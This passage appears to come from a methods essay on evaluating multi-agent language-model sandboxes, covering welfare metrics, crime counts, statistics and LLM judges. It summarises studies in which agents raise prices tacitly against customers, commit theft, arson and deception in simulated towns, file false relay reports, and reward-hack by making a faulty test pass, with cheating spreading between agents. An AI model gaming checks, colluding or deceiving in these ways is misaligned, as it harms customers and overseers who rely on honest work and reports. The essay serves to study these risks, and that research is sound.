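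These differences at the top are too small to support firm conclusions. In the debt game, agreements scored 0.627 and coalitions 0.555, with standard errors across the seven models of 0.18 and 0.15. Results also varied widely between models. DeepSeek's bank survived all five baseline runs, while four other models' banks failed every time. The prompt may also have contributed to the high failure rate, since it included a reminder to depositors that heavy withdrawals could signal elevated risk.

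The success rate can be misleading on its own because it can rise while welfare falls. When Claude Sonnet 5 played the crowdfunding game under the baseline rules, no project launched in five runs, and welfare was 0.630. With paid commitments, all five projects launched, but welfare fell to 0.588. Money that backers keep in the bank earns 3% a round, while pledged money earns nothing until the launch, so a late launch can produce less welfare than no launch.

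Weakest welfare is the lowest total welfare across the games, not the welfare of the worst-off agent. It helps to identify rules that work well in two settings and badly in a third. Because welfare within each game is a sum over agents, the metric doesn't show which agents bear the loss.

In the bank run, total welfare doesn't show how losses are distributed. The bank becomes insolvent once depositors have withdrawn about 8.48 of their 15 units. Those who left have 1.00 per unit, and those who stayed share what remains, about 0.84 per unit. If all 15 units had shared the loss equally, each would have received 0.93. The total is 13.94 in both cases, which is the worst possible and so scores 0. Every failed bank run under the baseline rules gets this score, because the bank sells all its assets at the same discount. The minimum payoff per unit would distinguish the two cases.

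### Whose welfare counts

Fu and colleagues also report the payoffs of the central player (the bank, borrower or founder) separately from everyone else's. This shows who gained, which the sum alone would not. Paid commitments raised the other participants' average score from 0.398 to 0.688 but left the central player's almost unchanged, at 0.347 compared with 0.345. The central player's score rose to 0.624 with agreements and 0.668 with coalitions.

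Everyone in those games is a player, but the customers who lose from high prices may not be agents at all. In *How language model agents reshape price competition*, Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) had language models set prices for sellers of an identical product. Customers bought 1,000 units per period from whichever seller was cheapest. Each unit cost 0.10 to supply and was worth 0.36 to a customer, so each period created a surplus of 260, and the price determined how sellers and customers divided it. The agents' prompts prohibited communication with competitors.

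| | Price | Sellers' share | Customers' share | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four agents that see rivals' prices | 0.360 | 100% | 0% | 260 |
| Two agents that see rivals' prices | 0.322 | 85% | 15% | 260 |
| Two agents that see summaries and update every 25 periods | 0.113 | 5% | 95% | 260 |

The four sellers in the top row each earn a profit of 65 per period. Across those four agents, the sum of payoffs, the minimum payoff and the Nash product are all as high as they can be, and the Gini coefficient and the Atkinson index are both 0. The sellers therefore score perfectly on every measure in this section, while the customers gain nothing from trading. In the bottom row, where the customers do well, the sellers' total profit is only about 13.

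Even with the customers included, the total is 260 in every row, because the sellers gain what the customers lose. The harm appears only when the customers' share is listed separately or when the welfare function gives weight to how the surplus is divided.

The four-agent result comes from one run of 300 periods, so it shows what can happen but not how often. The two-agent results are averages over five and ten runs. Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" because of its legal meaning, but whether the sellers colluded does not change what the customers paid.

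Calculating the customers' share took very little extra work. The customers are represented by a rule about what to buy and a number for what it is worth, rather than by language models, so code can calculate their gains from the lowest price. A designer who expects a sandbox to affect outsiders can often represent them this way, but has to do so before the run, because otherwise the environment state won't contain the data needed to calculate their losses.

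*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) studied markets in which high prices also reduce total welfare, because some customers stop buying. Four sellers with similar products set prices for 200 periods, with 20 runs for each combination of four inexpensive models. The paper measures customers' welfare as consumer surplus, the difference between what a purchase is worth to them and what they pay for it. Consumer surplus would be 1.02 under competition and 0.36 if the sellers acted as a monopoly.

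| | Sellers' total profit | Consumer surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Two Gemini and two Claude sellers | 0.764 | 0.353 |
| One seller from each of the four models | 0.335 | 0.978 |
| Four GPT sellers | 0.255 | 0.290 |

Seller profits and customer welfare both need to be reported, because neither can be inferred from the other. Of the eleven markets Lee tested, the one with Gemini and Claude earned the highest profits but left customers about as badly off as a monopoly would. The market with all four models earned less than half as much, and its customers were nearly as well off as they would be under competition. The GPT sellers' prices often drifted so high that they drove customers away, which left both sides with little.

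An outsider can be harmed even when an agent inside the sandbox is acting for them. In *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026), an AI shopping agent chooses a seller for a customer, and the customer's surplus is the product's quality minus its price. The average surplus was 0.303 in the fair version of the market. When the platform and the sellers both exploited the shopping agent, lower-quality sellers in better positions won more often, and the average surplus fell 37% to 0.191. When only the sellers exploited the agent, the average was 0.333, slightly higher than in the fair market. The agent picked a seller in every round under all three conditions, so the number of completed purchases would have been the same in each.

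## Counting broken rules

The sellers who kept prices high broke none of their sandbox's rules, so researchers needed an outcome metric to detect the harm. When a sandbox prohibits specific actions, as Emergence World does, a script can count hard violations by searching the event log for the tool calls for those actions. The script is simple to write, but its total depends on what the researcher decides to count.

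### What counts as one violation

Akkil and colleagues published an excerpt from the first 90 minutes of the Grok world:

- 18:25: Blackbox punches Anchor.
- 18:25: Anchor punches Blackbox.
- 19:33: Flora intimidates Anchor.
- 19:38: Flora steals credits from Anchor.
- 19:38: Anchor intimidates Flora.

The paper's crime measure covers successful punches, thefts and arson, so it would count three crimes here if every call succeeded. Intimidation also has its own tool, and including it would bring the total to five. A researcher who treats calls less than half an hour apart as one episode would count two episodes.

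Counting actions gives a better idea of how much damage agents do, while counting episodes shows how often trouble starts. But one episode can include many harmful actions. In the mixed world, an agent called Flora set 12 fires in one day, which might count as a single episode.

Attempts and completions also answer different questions. A failed theft costs the victim nothing, but it is evidence that the agent was willing to steal. The difference matters most when software limits what agents can do, as in Alqithami (2025), in *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS*. This study tests ways of policing agents that learn by trial and error and are not language models. In its resource-sharing game, each agent requests up to r_max units per step, and the software grants amounts that fit within the total capacity. The rule flags agent i at step t when

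granted amount(i, t) ≥ γ × r_max

where the designer chooses the share γ (gamma). Suppose that r_max is 10, γ is 0.8 and five agents each request 9 units. With a capacity of 45, they all get 9, and the rule flags all five. If the capacity is only 30 and the software divides it equally, they each get 6, and the rule flags nobody. The agents were equally greedy in both cases, which a rule based on *requests* would have shown.

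One method Alqithami tested was a guard that blocks excessive actions. It reduced executed violations to zero by construction, so we can't infer from that count what the agents would have done without the guard.

The group's size can also affect the score. Alqithami's formal analysis uses the share of steps with at least one violation as the score. If each agent independently breaks the rule in 1% of steps, a group of 10 has at least one violation in about 10% of steps, and a group of 100 in about 63%. The larger group scores more than six times worse even though its members behave no differently.

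Like GovSim's over-usage measure, a threshold for individual agents can miss overuse by the group. With r_max at 20 tons and γ at 0.8, the rule would flag only catches of 16 tons or more, so it would not flag the five fishers who wanted 12 tons each.

### Weighting by severity

A simple count gives a punch the same weight as a fire. Official crime statistics sometimes correct for this. Statistics Canada's Crime Severity Index, for example, combines the amount of reported crime with the seriousness of the offences. The Victoria Chamber's *Assessment Area 3* uses the index to track public safety in the city.

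Weighting violations by severity can reverse a comparison. In the mixed world, Akkil and colleagues attribute one theft and eight other violations, apparently punches or threats, to Blackbox. They attribute two fires and one punch or threat to Anchor. Blackbox has more violations, nine to three. But if a punch or threat counts as 1, a theft as 3 and a fire as 10, Anchor has the higher score, 21 to 11. These weights are invented, and any others would also need to be justified.

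It seems better to report damage in its own units where possible, such as credits lost or hours closed. The theft tool takes everything the victim has, up to ten credits, so one theft can take ten times as much as another, and the credit ledger records the loss. For fires, code can add up the hours that buildings were closed.

### Choosing a denominator

Press coverage mostly compared the worlds by their total crimes. Angelo (2026), in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society*, reported 683 crimes in the Gemini world and 183 in the Grok world. Gemini's total is nearly four times as high, but Gizmodo noted that its world ran for 15 days while Grok's lasted only four.

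One way to adjust for this is to divide by agent-days, where one agent-day is one agent living for one day.

| | Gemini world | Grok world |
|---|---|---|
| Total crimes | 683 | 183 |
| Agent-days, if all ten agents lived throughout | 150 | 40 |
| Crimes per agent-day | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| Violations per 100 actions, from the paper | 5.3 | 4.6 |

The fourfold difference disappears. But 40 agent-days is too high for Grok, because not all of its agents lived for four full days. If they lived for three days on average, their rate would be 6.1, a third higher than Gemini's. The run lengths are also approximate. The paper's daily figures cover 17 calendar dates for Gemini and six for Grok, some of them presumably partial days, so small differences between these rates mean little.

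Crime rates for people have the same problem of whom to count in the denominator. The Welsh Government's *Welsh Index of Multiple Deprivation (WIMD) 2025 technical report* bases its rate of public order offences on the number of residents plus an estimate of the people who work in the area but live elsewhere. The equivalent in a sandbox is to count each agent only while it is alive, which is easy if the log records when each agent dies.

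Gemini has a slightly higher violation rate per action than Grok. This rate measures how likely an agent's next action is to be a violation, whereas the rate per agent-day is closer to what its neighbours experience. The two can differ a lot for individual agents. In the mixed world, Flora and Mira committed similar numbers of violations (114 and 102), but their rates per action were 7.8% and 3.1% because Mira took more than twice as many actions.

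A third option is to divide the number of violations by the number of opportunities to commit them. An agent can only rob someone nearby, so one that stays home alone may have a clean record because it has no one to rob. Suppose two agents each commit ten thefts, but one was near a neighbour with credits on 1,000 turns and the other on only 20. The first stole at 1% of its opportunities and the second at 50%. Calculating this rate requires a record of where every agent was and what it held on each turn. The calculation is much easier in Alqithami's game, because every agent makes exactly one request per step.

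Denominators also help explain changes over time. The mixed world's cumulative crime count rose quickly and then levelled off. In their paper, Akkil and colleagues interpret the plateau as either saturation or emerging restraint, but in their earlier announcement of the study they linked it to the deaths of seven agents. With only three agents left, crime would probably have slowed even if none had become more restrained. A daily rate per living agent would help distinguish these explanations.

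### Three totals for the same world

The mixed world has three competing totals:

| Source | Total | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement and press reports | 352 | "Crimes", without a precise definition |
| Sum of the paper's per-agent table | 237 | Described as punches, thefts and arson |
| Unchecked output of the paper's classifier | 600 | Any logged action that an LLM judge flagged |

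Desmarais was among the journalists who reported 352. The sum of 237 consists of 24 thefts, 55 fires and 158 other violations.

The paper partly explains the 600. Its classifier counts failed attempts, and if an agent writes in its memory that it stole credits, the classifier can count the note as another theft. It is also instructed to count intimidation as violence and to look for deception. Deception accounts for only 28 flags, though, and the classifier's total exceeds the table's by 363. The paper doesn't give the number of flags due to attempts, retellings or intimidation.

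According to the announcement, crimes levelled off after April 8, but the classifier's running total rose from 410 on that date to 600 by the end. The total may have kept rising because some of the later flags were for agents writing about earlier crimes, though nobody has published a check of this.

The paper does not explain the gap between 352 and 237. The higher figure may include more intimidation. Akkil and colleagues list intimidation with arson and theft under the same safety indicator on the project's GitHub page, but the paper's definition omits it. However, the per-agent table seems to include at least some threats already. It lists two thefts and one other violation for an agent called Kade, and the paper's account of Kade's behaviour identifies that other violation as a call to the intimidation tool.

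The number of fires is also uncertain. The table lists 28 for Flora, but elsewhere the paper reports 56, twice as many. One figure might include failed attempts, or the log might contain two entries per fire. Using 56 would raise the table's sum to 265, still 87 short of 352.

The choice of instrument affects comparisons between worlds as well as the totals:

| World | Reported crimes | Classifier flags |
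|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 683 | 1,018 |
| Grok | 183 | 414 |
| Mixed | 352 | 600 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 23 |

The classifier's total is about 1.5 times the reported total for Gemini and 2.3 times for Grok. The rates per agent-day, which were equal under the reported totals, become 6.8 for Gemini and 10.4 for Grok under the classifier's. A study should therefore publish the exact query behind its count, including the tool names and the test for success, so that others can reproduce the number from the log.

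### Who decides what is a crime

The researchers chose the three tools in the paper's crime measure. The paper also lists deception and resource hoarding as explicitly prohibited, but the prompts, tool descriptions and founding constitution it reproduces ban only violence, theft and arson. No tool is specific to hoarding, and the classifier found no cases of it in any world. Akkil and colleagues attribute the lack of cases to the classifier's input, which was limited to 50 actions at a time. Code could check credit balances for hoarding, but someone would first have to decide how many credits count as hoarding.

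The agents also made laws, such as the 32 articles that the Claude world added to its constitution, but breaking one would not register as a crime. On the first day, the Claude world's agents approved an "inaction tax" that redistributes credits from stagnant agents. The crime count includes punching an agent or taking its credits with the theft tool, but not taking credits through this tax or voting to remove an agent permanently. These distinctions may be reasonable, and human societies make similar ones, but they mean that a majority can harm a minority without affecting the crime count.

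### Prompts that suggest the crime

The prompt's wording can also affect the count. Every Emergence World agent receives the theft tool's name and instructions for using it, with a warning that stealing is illegal, risky and could damage relationships "if you get caught". The arson tool's description reserves it for characters "driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos", which a model playing a role could take as permission. Some roles are also combative. The intelligence specialist's instructions include "Take what you can", and the resource strategist may use credits to destabilise rivals.

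Akkil and colleagues deliberately included the forbidden tools to confront agents with moral dilemmas. The counts therefore measure how agents respond when someone points out an opportunity for crime, not how often they would think of it themselves. Researchers could separate the two by rerunning the same world with neutral roles, or by leaving the tools available but removing them from the main prompt, but the five-world study did neither.

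The roles do not determine behaviour. The conflict mediator, whose role calls for physical confrontations, committed three violations in the mixed world, while two other agents running on the same Gemini model committed 216 between them. Kade, the risk researcher, committed no violations in its 1,826 actions in the Claude world, but 3.6% of its actions in the Grok world were violations.

According to Live Science, the researchers attribute the crimes to agents having ample time to develop distinct personalities and behaviours. This doesn't fit the Grok world very well, because violence began there within hours and half the agents had committed violations by the end of the first day. The agents had their prompts and roles from the first turn, so these seem at least as likely to have contributed, although they don't explain the differences between worlds.

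### Harm by omission

The GPT-5-mini world had only two crimes, but all ten agents died because they neglected their own upkeep. There were 683 crimes in the Gemini world, where everyone survived. Akkil and colleagues suggest that a low crime count under sustained pressure indicates robust adherence to norms, but it can also mean that the agents did very little. If the two crimes and the paper's crime rate of 0.4% per action come from the same data, the GPT-5-mini agents took only about 500 actions, or roughly seven per agent per day. By the same calculation, the Gemini agents each took about 86 per day.

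The prompt warned agents in capital letters that they would die if their energy reached zero, but letting their energy run out was not a crime. Their inactivity did break the town's founding constitution, which makes failing to participate a violation of civic duty. In the GPT-5-mini world, proposals came up for a vote and no agent voted. The crime count has no category for this because not voting produces no tool call to detect.

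Code can count omissions if the designer turns a duty into a minimum amount and a deadline. Alqithami does this in a second game, where agents contribute to a common pot that benefits everyone, and the rule flags any agent that contributes less than a set minimum in a step. In Emergence World, a similar rule could flag an agent that has less than 20% energy and enough credits to recharge but doesn't recharge within six hours. Agents fail to do countless things at any moment, so the total depends entirely on which duties the designer writes down.

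Code could also use the credit ledger to separate agents that neglected to recharge and died with unspent credits from those that had run out and could not recharge. For the second group, it could check whether any neighbour had credits to spare, since letting someone die for lack of a credit doesn't break any of the town's criminal prohibitions either.

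## Testing whether the failure comes from the group

Counts of deaths and broken rules can't show whether each agent in the GPT-5-mini world would have survived alone. Classifying the failure doesn't show this either. *Agentic Microphysics* (2026) points out that a taxonomy can name collusion or herding but can't determine which rules, information or mix of agents are enough to produce it. To find out, researchers have to change one thing about the group, keep everything else the same and see whether the failure goes away.

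| Comparison | Result to look for | What that result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| The same agent alone | It does fine | That the group's failure is just many individual failures |
| The same agents without communication | They still fail | That the agents talked each other into it |
| Different group sizes | The outcome changes | That a test at one size holds for other sizes |
| The same model in single-model and mixed populations | Its behaviour changes | That the behaviour is a fixed property of the model |

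An agent tested alone needs a task scaled down to match. One of the four energy producers, for example, would get a quarter of the reserve and a quarter of its regrowth. If it drained that too, the cause would be impatience rather than sharing. An Emergence World agent living alone would need a new source of credits, since grants depend on neighbours' votes. The energy run already serves as the comparison without communication, because the producers could not send messages and drained the reserve anyway.

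### Alone and in a team

A comparison with lone agents can mislead if the group also gets different instructions. This happened in an experiment on reward hacking, which means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems in which one visible test requires a wrong answer, so correct code always fails it. Vaid told the agents not to tailor their code to the tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

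Agents running GPT-5.6 Luna cheated 7% of the time when alone and 33% of the time in the first round of teamwork. They can't have picked this up from teammates, because the shared record of the team's submissions was still empty. But the team instructions included an extra sentence stating that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. When Vaid gave this sentence to lone agents, 30 of 68 cheated, and when Vaid removed it from the team instructions, only 4 of 68 agents in teams did. The sentence seems to explain nearly all of the 33%, which the paper presents as cheating that emerges spontaneously in teams.

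Seeing a teammate cheat can make an agent more likely to cheat. In later rounds, 94% of agents cheated if the record contained an accepted cheat, compared with 4% if it contained only honest work. This gap may overstate the effect, because a problem that is easy to cheat on will lead to both more cheats in the record and more cheating by the agents who read it. Vaid therefore also planted records to control what each agent saw. One accepted cheat in the record raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

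The record could work by suggesting that cheating is allowed or by showing agents how to do it. Permission matters, because adding a line about an audit reversing the acceptance lowered copying from 96% to 68%. But 59 of 172 agents cheated after seeing a cheat that an AI reviewer had nearly always rejected, so many seem to have used the record as a source of working code. Agents copied the cheat in 84 of 84 cases when it came from a teammate and in 72 of 84 when the record presented it as their own earlier attempt, so much of the effect doesn't require a teammate, only a shared file with a cheat in it.

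### What passes between agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating would spread. Each agent saw the code its six neighbours had submitted in the previous round, without labels. Every network included one planted agent that always cheated and 64 that always submitted honest code. Among the other agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

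This comparison is less controlled than the one with planted records, because most of the cheating neighbours were ordinary agents that had started to cheat. Two neighbours may cheat for a shared reason, such as having seen honest code fail, rather than because one copied the other. In a separate experiment with no cheats in view, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail, while almost none did when the record was empty. Contagion probably still accounts for most of the gap, given how strongly agents responded to planted cheats.

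Messages can prevent a failure as well as cause one. Cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but was only 12% after three rounds when they posted warnings that the test was faulty. A group that fails in a test without communication might therefore not fail if its members could talk.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) simulated 15 kinds of group failure in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*. They say they isolated causes by keeping the prompts fixed and changing only features of the interaction, but in their pricing experiment only the prompts differed, and the three sellers could always message each other. The sellers colluded in one of five runs with a basic prompt, in none of five when the prompt advised them to value long-term returns, and in three of five when it also gave them a patient, long-term persona. The experiment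 had no condition in which the sellers couldn't message each other, so the results don't show whether messaging affected collusion.

Another of their experiments does change a rule. Three agents need the same processor, which is cheap for 20 hours and then becomes too expensive for any of them. Each job has a six-hour stage followed by a four-hour stage. An agent that finishes a stage goes to the back of the queue, but it may first move one other agent to the front. When this move was free, two agents tended to promote each other and finish their jobs, leaving the third with no cheap time. When the move cost $80, only one agent finished.

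The two-agent alliance that Huang and colleagues call a monopolisation failure was unfair to the third agent, but it completed as many jobs as possible. The three jobs together need 30 hours, so at most two can finish in the time available. Under the ordinary queue, the three first stages would take 18 hours, leaving too little time for any second stage, so no job would finish. As with the planner calculation for the energy reserve, one has to know what the group could have achieved before calling the outcome a failure.

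The study's abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, concludes that existing safeguards on individual agents cannot prevent these risks by themselves. The experiments make this plausible, but a few runs of each small game are weak evidence for such a general claim.

### Group size

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) uses a game simple enough to simulate with thousands of agents. In each turn, two randomly chosen agents pick one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five encounters. The game rewards agents only for matching their current partner, but in nearly all cases the whole population ends up using the same word.

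Flint and colleagues measured how likely each of four models was to pick each word given every possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate agents, because running a language model for every choice would be too expensive. They could then run the game 1,000 times with groups of 24, and 100,000 times at each of the four sizes below. The lone-agent baseline is the model's choice when its memory is empty.

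A lone GPT-4o agent has almost no preference between the words "White" and "African", but groups of three settled on "African" 60% of the time, groups of ten 72%, groups of a hundred 98%, and groups of a thousand every time. Interaction can also reverse a preference. Individual Llama 3.1 agents prefer "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more lean towards "gay", so a test with five agents would have missed the reversal.

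The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. So a developer can't test one "large enough" group and assume the result will hold for bigger ones.

Flint and colleagues use "misalignment" to mean a gap between individual preferences and the collective outcome, not a conflict with human values. Their agents settled on a word, which harms nobody, so the study shows that size can change what a group does, but not that larger groups do more damage. In Vaid's experiments, size alone made almost no difference to cheating. With an empty record, 0 of 155 agents cheated in teams of seven and 2 of 159 in teams of 256.

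### Who is in the group

Researchers can also keep the group's size fixed and change its members. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this in CIVA, a sandbox town whose residents all run GPT-4o. Residents work in factories and die if they lack the resources they need each day. They can give each other resources, attack each other or use resources to create new residents. Zhang and colleagues added a short statement to the prompts saying, for example, that the resident values power or rejects benevolence. Their main metric is the average population over the run, divided by the starting population.

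The population quickly collapsed when every agent rejected benevolence and shrank when every agent valued power, but it grew for a while when every agent rejected tradition. Zhang and colleagues then gave the statement to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the agents. They report that the population changed abruptly at intermediate shares. This would suggest that the agents' effects on one another matter, because if an agent's values affected only its own fate, the population should change roughly in proportion to the share of agents given the statement.

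It is unclear where these tipping points are. For rejecting benevolence, the abrupt change is at about 25% in the main text but about 50% in the appendix. For valuing power, it is at 75% in the main text, while the appendix describes a population close to zero by 50%. Each level had only three runs of 15 agents, too few to locate a threshold and perhaps too few to show that one exists.

CIVA also doesn't show well-behaved agents failing as a group. The prompt for rejecting benevolence tells agents to disregard the well-being of others, and a successful attack kills its victim. Some of the collapse may be the sum of many individual attacks. Rerunning the town with attacks disabled would show how much of the decline remains.

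In Emergence World, Grok agents committed violations in 4.6% of their actions in their own world but only 0.4% in the mixed world, which at first looks like stronger evidence for the influence of the group. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the low-violation majority suppressed the Grok agents' misconduct. Gemini's rate also fell, from 5.3% to 4.2%, while Claude's and GPT-5-mini's rose very slightly.

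Grok's tenfold drop could have other causes. The mixed world had only three Grok agents, and one of them, the intelligence specialist, committed nine of their ten violations. The Grok world's 4.6% covers all ten roles, including the conflict mediator and the resource strategist, which were both in that world's early fights. The Grok world also lasted only a few days, so the two rates cover different periods. Comparing the same three roles over the same opening days would address both problems, but it would still compare only one run of each world.

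### Why the run is the unit of analysis

The Grok agents' actions were not independent of one another, so treating each as a separate observation overstates the evidence for Grok's improvement. The agents took 2,277 actions in the mixed world and about 4,000 in their own (183 crimes at a rate of 4.6%). If those actions were independent, the difference in crime rates would be more than eleven standard errors. But in the Grok world, one punch provoked another within the same minute, and the quarrels continued from there. A bad first hour can therefore raise the crime count for a whole run.

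For k runs of m actions each, a standard formula gives the number of independent observations that the data are worth:

effective sample size = (k × m) ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here ρ (rho) is the correlation between two actions from the same run. Suppose five runs contain 10,000 actions each. If ρ is 0.01, the 50,000 actions are worth about 495 independent ones, and if ρ is 0.1, they are worth about 50. Longer runs barely help, because the effective sample size cannot exceed k ÷ ρ. For an outcome that happens at most once per run, such as collapse, five runs provide five observations.

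Five collapses in five runs are compatible with a true collapse rate as low as about 48%, the lower limit of an exact 95% confidence interval. At that rate, all five runs would collapse about 2.5% of the time (0.48⁵). When all n runs collapse, the lower limit is 0.025^(1/n).

| Runs, all of which collapse | Lowest collapse rate in the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 48% |
| 10 | 69% |
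| 20 | 83% |

The same method gives wide intervals for the sellers in the study by Huang and colleagues. The sellers colluded in three of five runs with one prompt, so the true rate could be anywhere from 15% to 95%, and in none of five with another, where the true rate could be as high as 52%. The difference between the two prompts could easily be chance (p = 0.17 on Fisher's exact test). In another experiment, three agents had to claim three tasks between them, two of which paid badly. All three runs failed, so the true failure rate could be as low as 29%.

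Three runs per condition are too few to show a difference in a yes-or-no outcome at the usual 5% significance level. Even if every run collapses in one condition and none does in the other, p is 0.10. With four runs per condition, the same split gives a p of 0.03.

Agents that can influence one another count as one run. In Vaid's planted-record experiments, agents worked separately, so 84 agents count as 84 short runs. Several agents shared each problem, which the analysis takes into account. In the networks, agents did influence one another, so each network is one run. The comparison between 30% cheating without warnings and 12% with them has 764 agents but only four networks on each side, since each network has 191 agents that Vaid did not plant. All of this cheating occurred on one programming problem. On the other problem, none of the 3,055 submissions from unplanted agents involved cheating.

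Counting too many observations also affects claims about frequency. Huang and colleagues had one drone relay information to another and found that 72 of its 128 reports were false. The reports came from eight runs, in which the share of false reports ranged from 37.5% to 75%. False reporting was clearly common in this set-up, but the 56% average is less precise than it would be with 128 independent reports.

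### Reading several indicators together

Even with enough runs, researchers still have to decide which outcomes matter. Akkil and colleagues score each world on eleven indicators: survival, crime, voting, places explored, tools explored, public writing, relationships, the economy, new constitutional articles, soft violations and new tools. The ranking of the worlds changes from one indicator to the next.

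| | Claude | Gemini | Mixed | Grok | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survivors out of ten | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Places visited by at least three agents | 88% | 94% | 100% | 65% | 24% |
| Standard tools used by at least three agents | 73% | 77% | 82% | 56% | 21% |
| Public posts | 249 | 281 | 360 | 18 | 12 |
| New constitutional articles | 32 | 12 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| Credits given per agent per day | 0.81 | 1.40 | 4.44 | – | – |
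| Confirmed deceptions | 18 | 5 | 12 | 4 | 0 |

The mixed world leads on exploration, writing and generosity, although seven of its ten agents died. The GPT-5-mini world is last or joint last on everything except deception, where it has a perfect score.

A single index would hide these disagreements, and its ranking would depend on which rows it included. Suppose we divide each world's score by the best score on that row and average five rows: survivors, places, tools, posts and constitutional articles. Claude gets 0.89, Gemini 0.81 and the mixed world 0.75. If we replace constitutional articles with credits given, the order reverses, with the mixed world at 0.86, Gemini at 0.79 and Claude at 0.73. Neither choice of rows is obviously wrong, and neither index includes crime.

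The "healthy" bands given for some indicators are conventions. Akkil and colleagues consider it healthy if 55% to 85% of votes are in favour of proposals, and call lower rates gridlock and higher rates rubber-stamping. They don't derive these limits from how well towns with different approval rates did, and five towns would be too few to do so. The Claude world, at 98%, falls in the rubber-stamping band. But a proposal there passed automatically once six agents besides the proposer had voted for it, and the world averaged 5.7 votes per proposal. Voting may often have ended before any opponents took part, so the 98% could reflect the voting procedure as much as a lack of independent thought.

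Under another band, a town counts as well connected if its agents have labelled more than 40% of the possible relationships between them. The available labels include "rival", so a town made up mostly of rivals could count as well connected. The Gemini world had the densest network of relationships, at 48%, and also the most crime.

Disagreements between metrics can help explain what happened. In CIVA, making agents value power reduced cooperation and communication but raised output per resident. This could mean that power-seeking agents were more productive, or that the population shrank and left more for each survivor. Checking both total output and the number of residents would help distinguish these explanations.

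It helps to choose one or two main outcomes before the runs start and use the rest to explain them. With eleven independent indicators and no real difference between two conditions, there is a 43% chance that at least one indicator will pass a 5% significance test. Vaid fixed the primary outcome and the comparisons in advance for each experiment, and adjusted for the number of comparisons. For a town like Emergence World, survival is a natural main outcome because agents can't recover from death but can always write more blog posts.

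### Predicting the outcome from the first week

Akkil and colleagues also say that the worlds had diverged within the first week and each world's eventual label was essentially fixed by then. They infer that predicting long-run outcomes from early data looks tractable. Their daily counts give little support even to this modest claim.

For two of the five worlds, there was nothing left to predict. The Grok and GPT-5-mini worlds had both ended within the first seven calendar dates. The LLM judge's unchecked flags, which Akkil and colleagues list by day, show what an observer would have known about the other three:

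| | Flags after 7 dates | Total if that pace had continued for 17 dates | Actual total after 17 dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0 | 0 | 29 |
| Gemini | 249 | 605 | 1,018 |
| Mixed | 127 | 308 | 600 |

The first flags in the Claude world came on the tenth date, so a forecast based on the first week would have missed the deception. After a week, the mixed world had about half as many flags as the Gemini world. Anyone judging danger by flags would have worried more about the Gemini world, where every agent survived, than about the mixed world, where seven died.

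A forecast from early data also has to be more accurate than a guess made on the first day. Akkil and colleagues found the same broad pattern each time they repeated a configuration, which suggests that one can predict the outcome fairly well before the run begins just from knowing the model. Early data would be more useful for predicting which runs of the same configuration will collapse.

CIVA provides a possible warning sign. Systems close to a tipping point often recover more slowly from small disturbances, so today's deviation from the average becomes a better guide to tomorrow's. Zhang and colleagues found that this day-to-day correlation was 0.985 in the ordinary town and 0.993 when half the agents rejected benevolence, a change that made collapse more likely. It was 0.958 when half rejected tradition, a change that made the town more stable. But they calculated these figures from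 completed runs that had not collapsed, and the gap between 0.985 and 0.993 is so small that an operator with one week of data from one town would struggle to detect it.

To test early prediction properly, researchers could run the same configuration dozens of times and choose a forecasting rule using half the runs. They would then apply the rule to the other half on a fixed day, leaving out any run that had ended by then.

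## Building a judge for multi-agent logs

The flags in that forecast came from an LLM judge, and a judge with a different design would have produced different totals. Dubois and colleagues divide log analysis into seven steps:

1. Define the purpose of the analysis.
2. Prepare a database of logs.
3. Explore the logs, partly by reading them.
4. Refine the research question.
5. Develop a scanner, their term for any automated method of finding patterns in logs, including an LLM judge.
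6. Validate the scanner.
7. Use the results.

Their worked example has one agent per log. A population of agents needs extra work, mostly in steps 2 and 5.

Suppose that ten agents depend on a shared store of energy. Three of them, the stewards, approve or refuse requests from the other seven, and the rules let them refuse any request. In one run, some agents run out of energy while the store is 80% full. The researcher suspects that the stewards agreed to withhold it. (This sandbox and its numbers are invented.)

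### From a purpose to a definition

The purpose can start broad, such as learning why agents ran out of energy when there was plenty. The researcher then reads some of the logs before writing any prompt. Dubois and colleagues suggest choosing some samples strategically and reading about five turns on either side of a moment of interest. These samples could include refusals made while the store was nearly full and some runs in which nobody went short. The stewards' messages are a sensible place to start, because Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) found in *Colosseum* that colluders in a simulated hospital achieved their aims more reliably when they included the agent that allocates shared supplies.

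Reading the logs may also turn up innocent agreements, such as one to save energy for the night. In the lake game, an agreement to take less keeps the fish alive, so a judge that flagged every agreement to hold back would flag the best-run groups.

*Sticky Collusion* (2026) has a useful model for the definition. It studies pairs of agents that check each other's work and may agree to approve it regardless of quality. Its judge prompt, from Shi and colleagues, requires a two-sided arrangement, such as each agent promising to approve the other's work. By that standard, one steward's proposal to refuse requests isn't an agreement until another steward commits to it.

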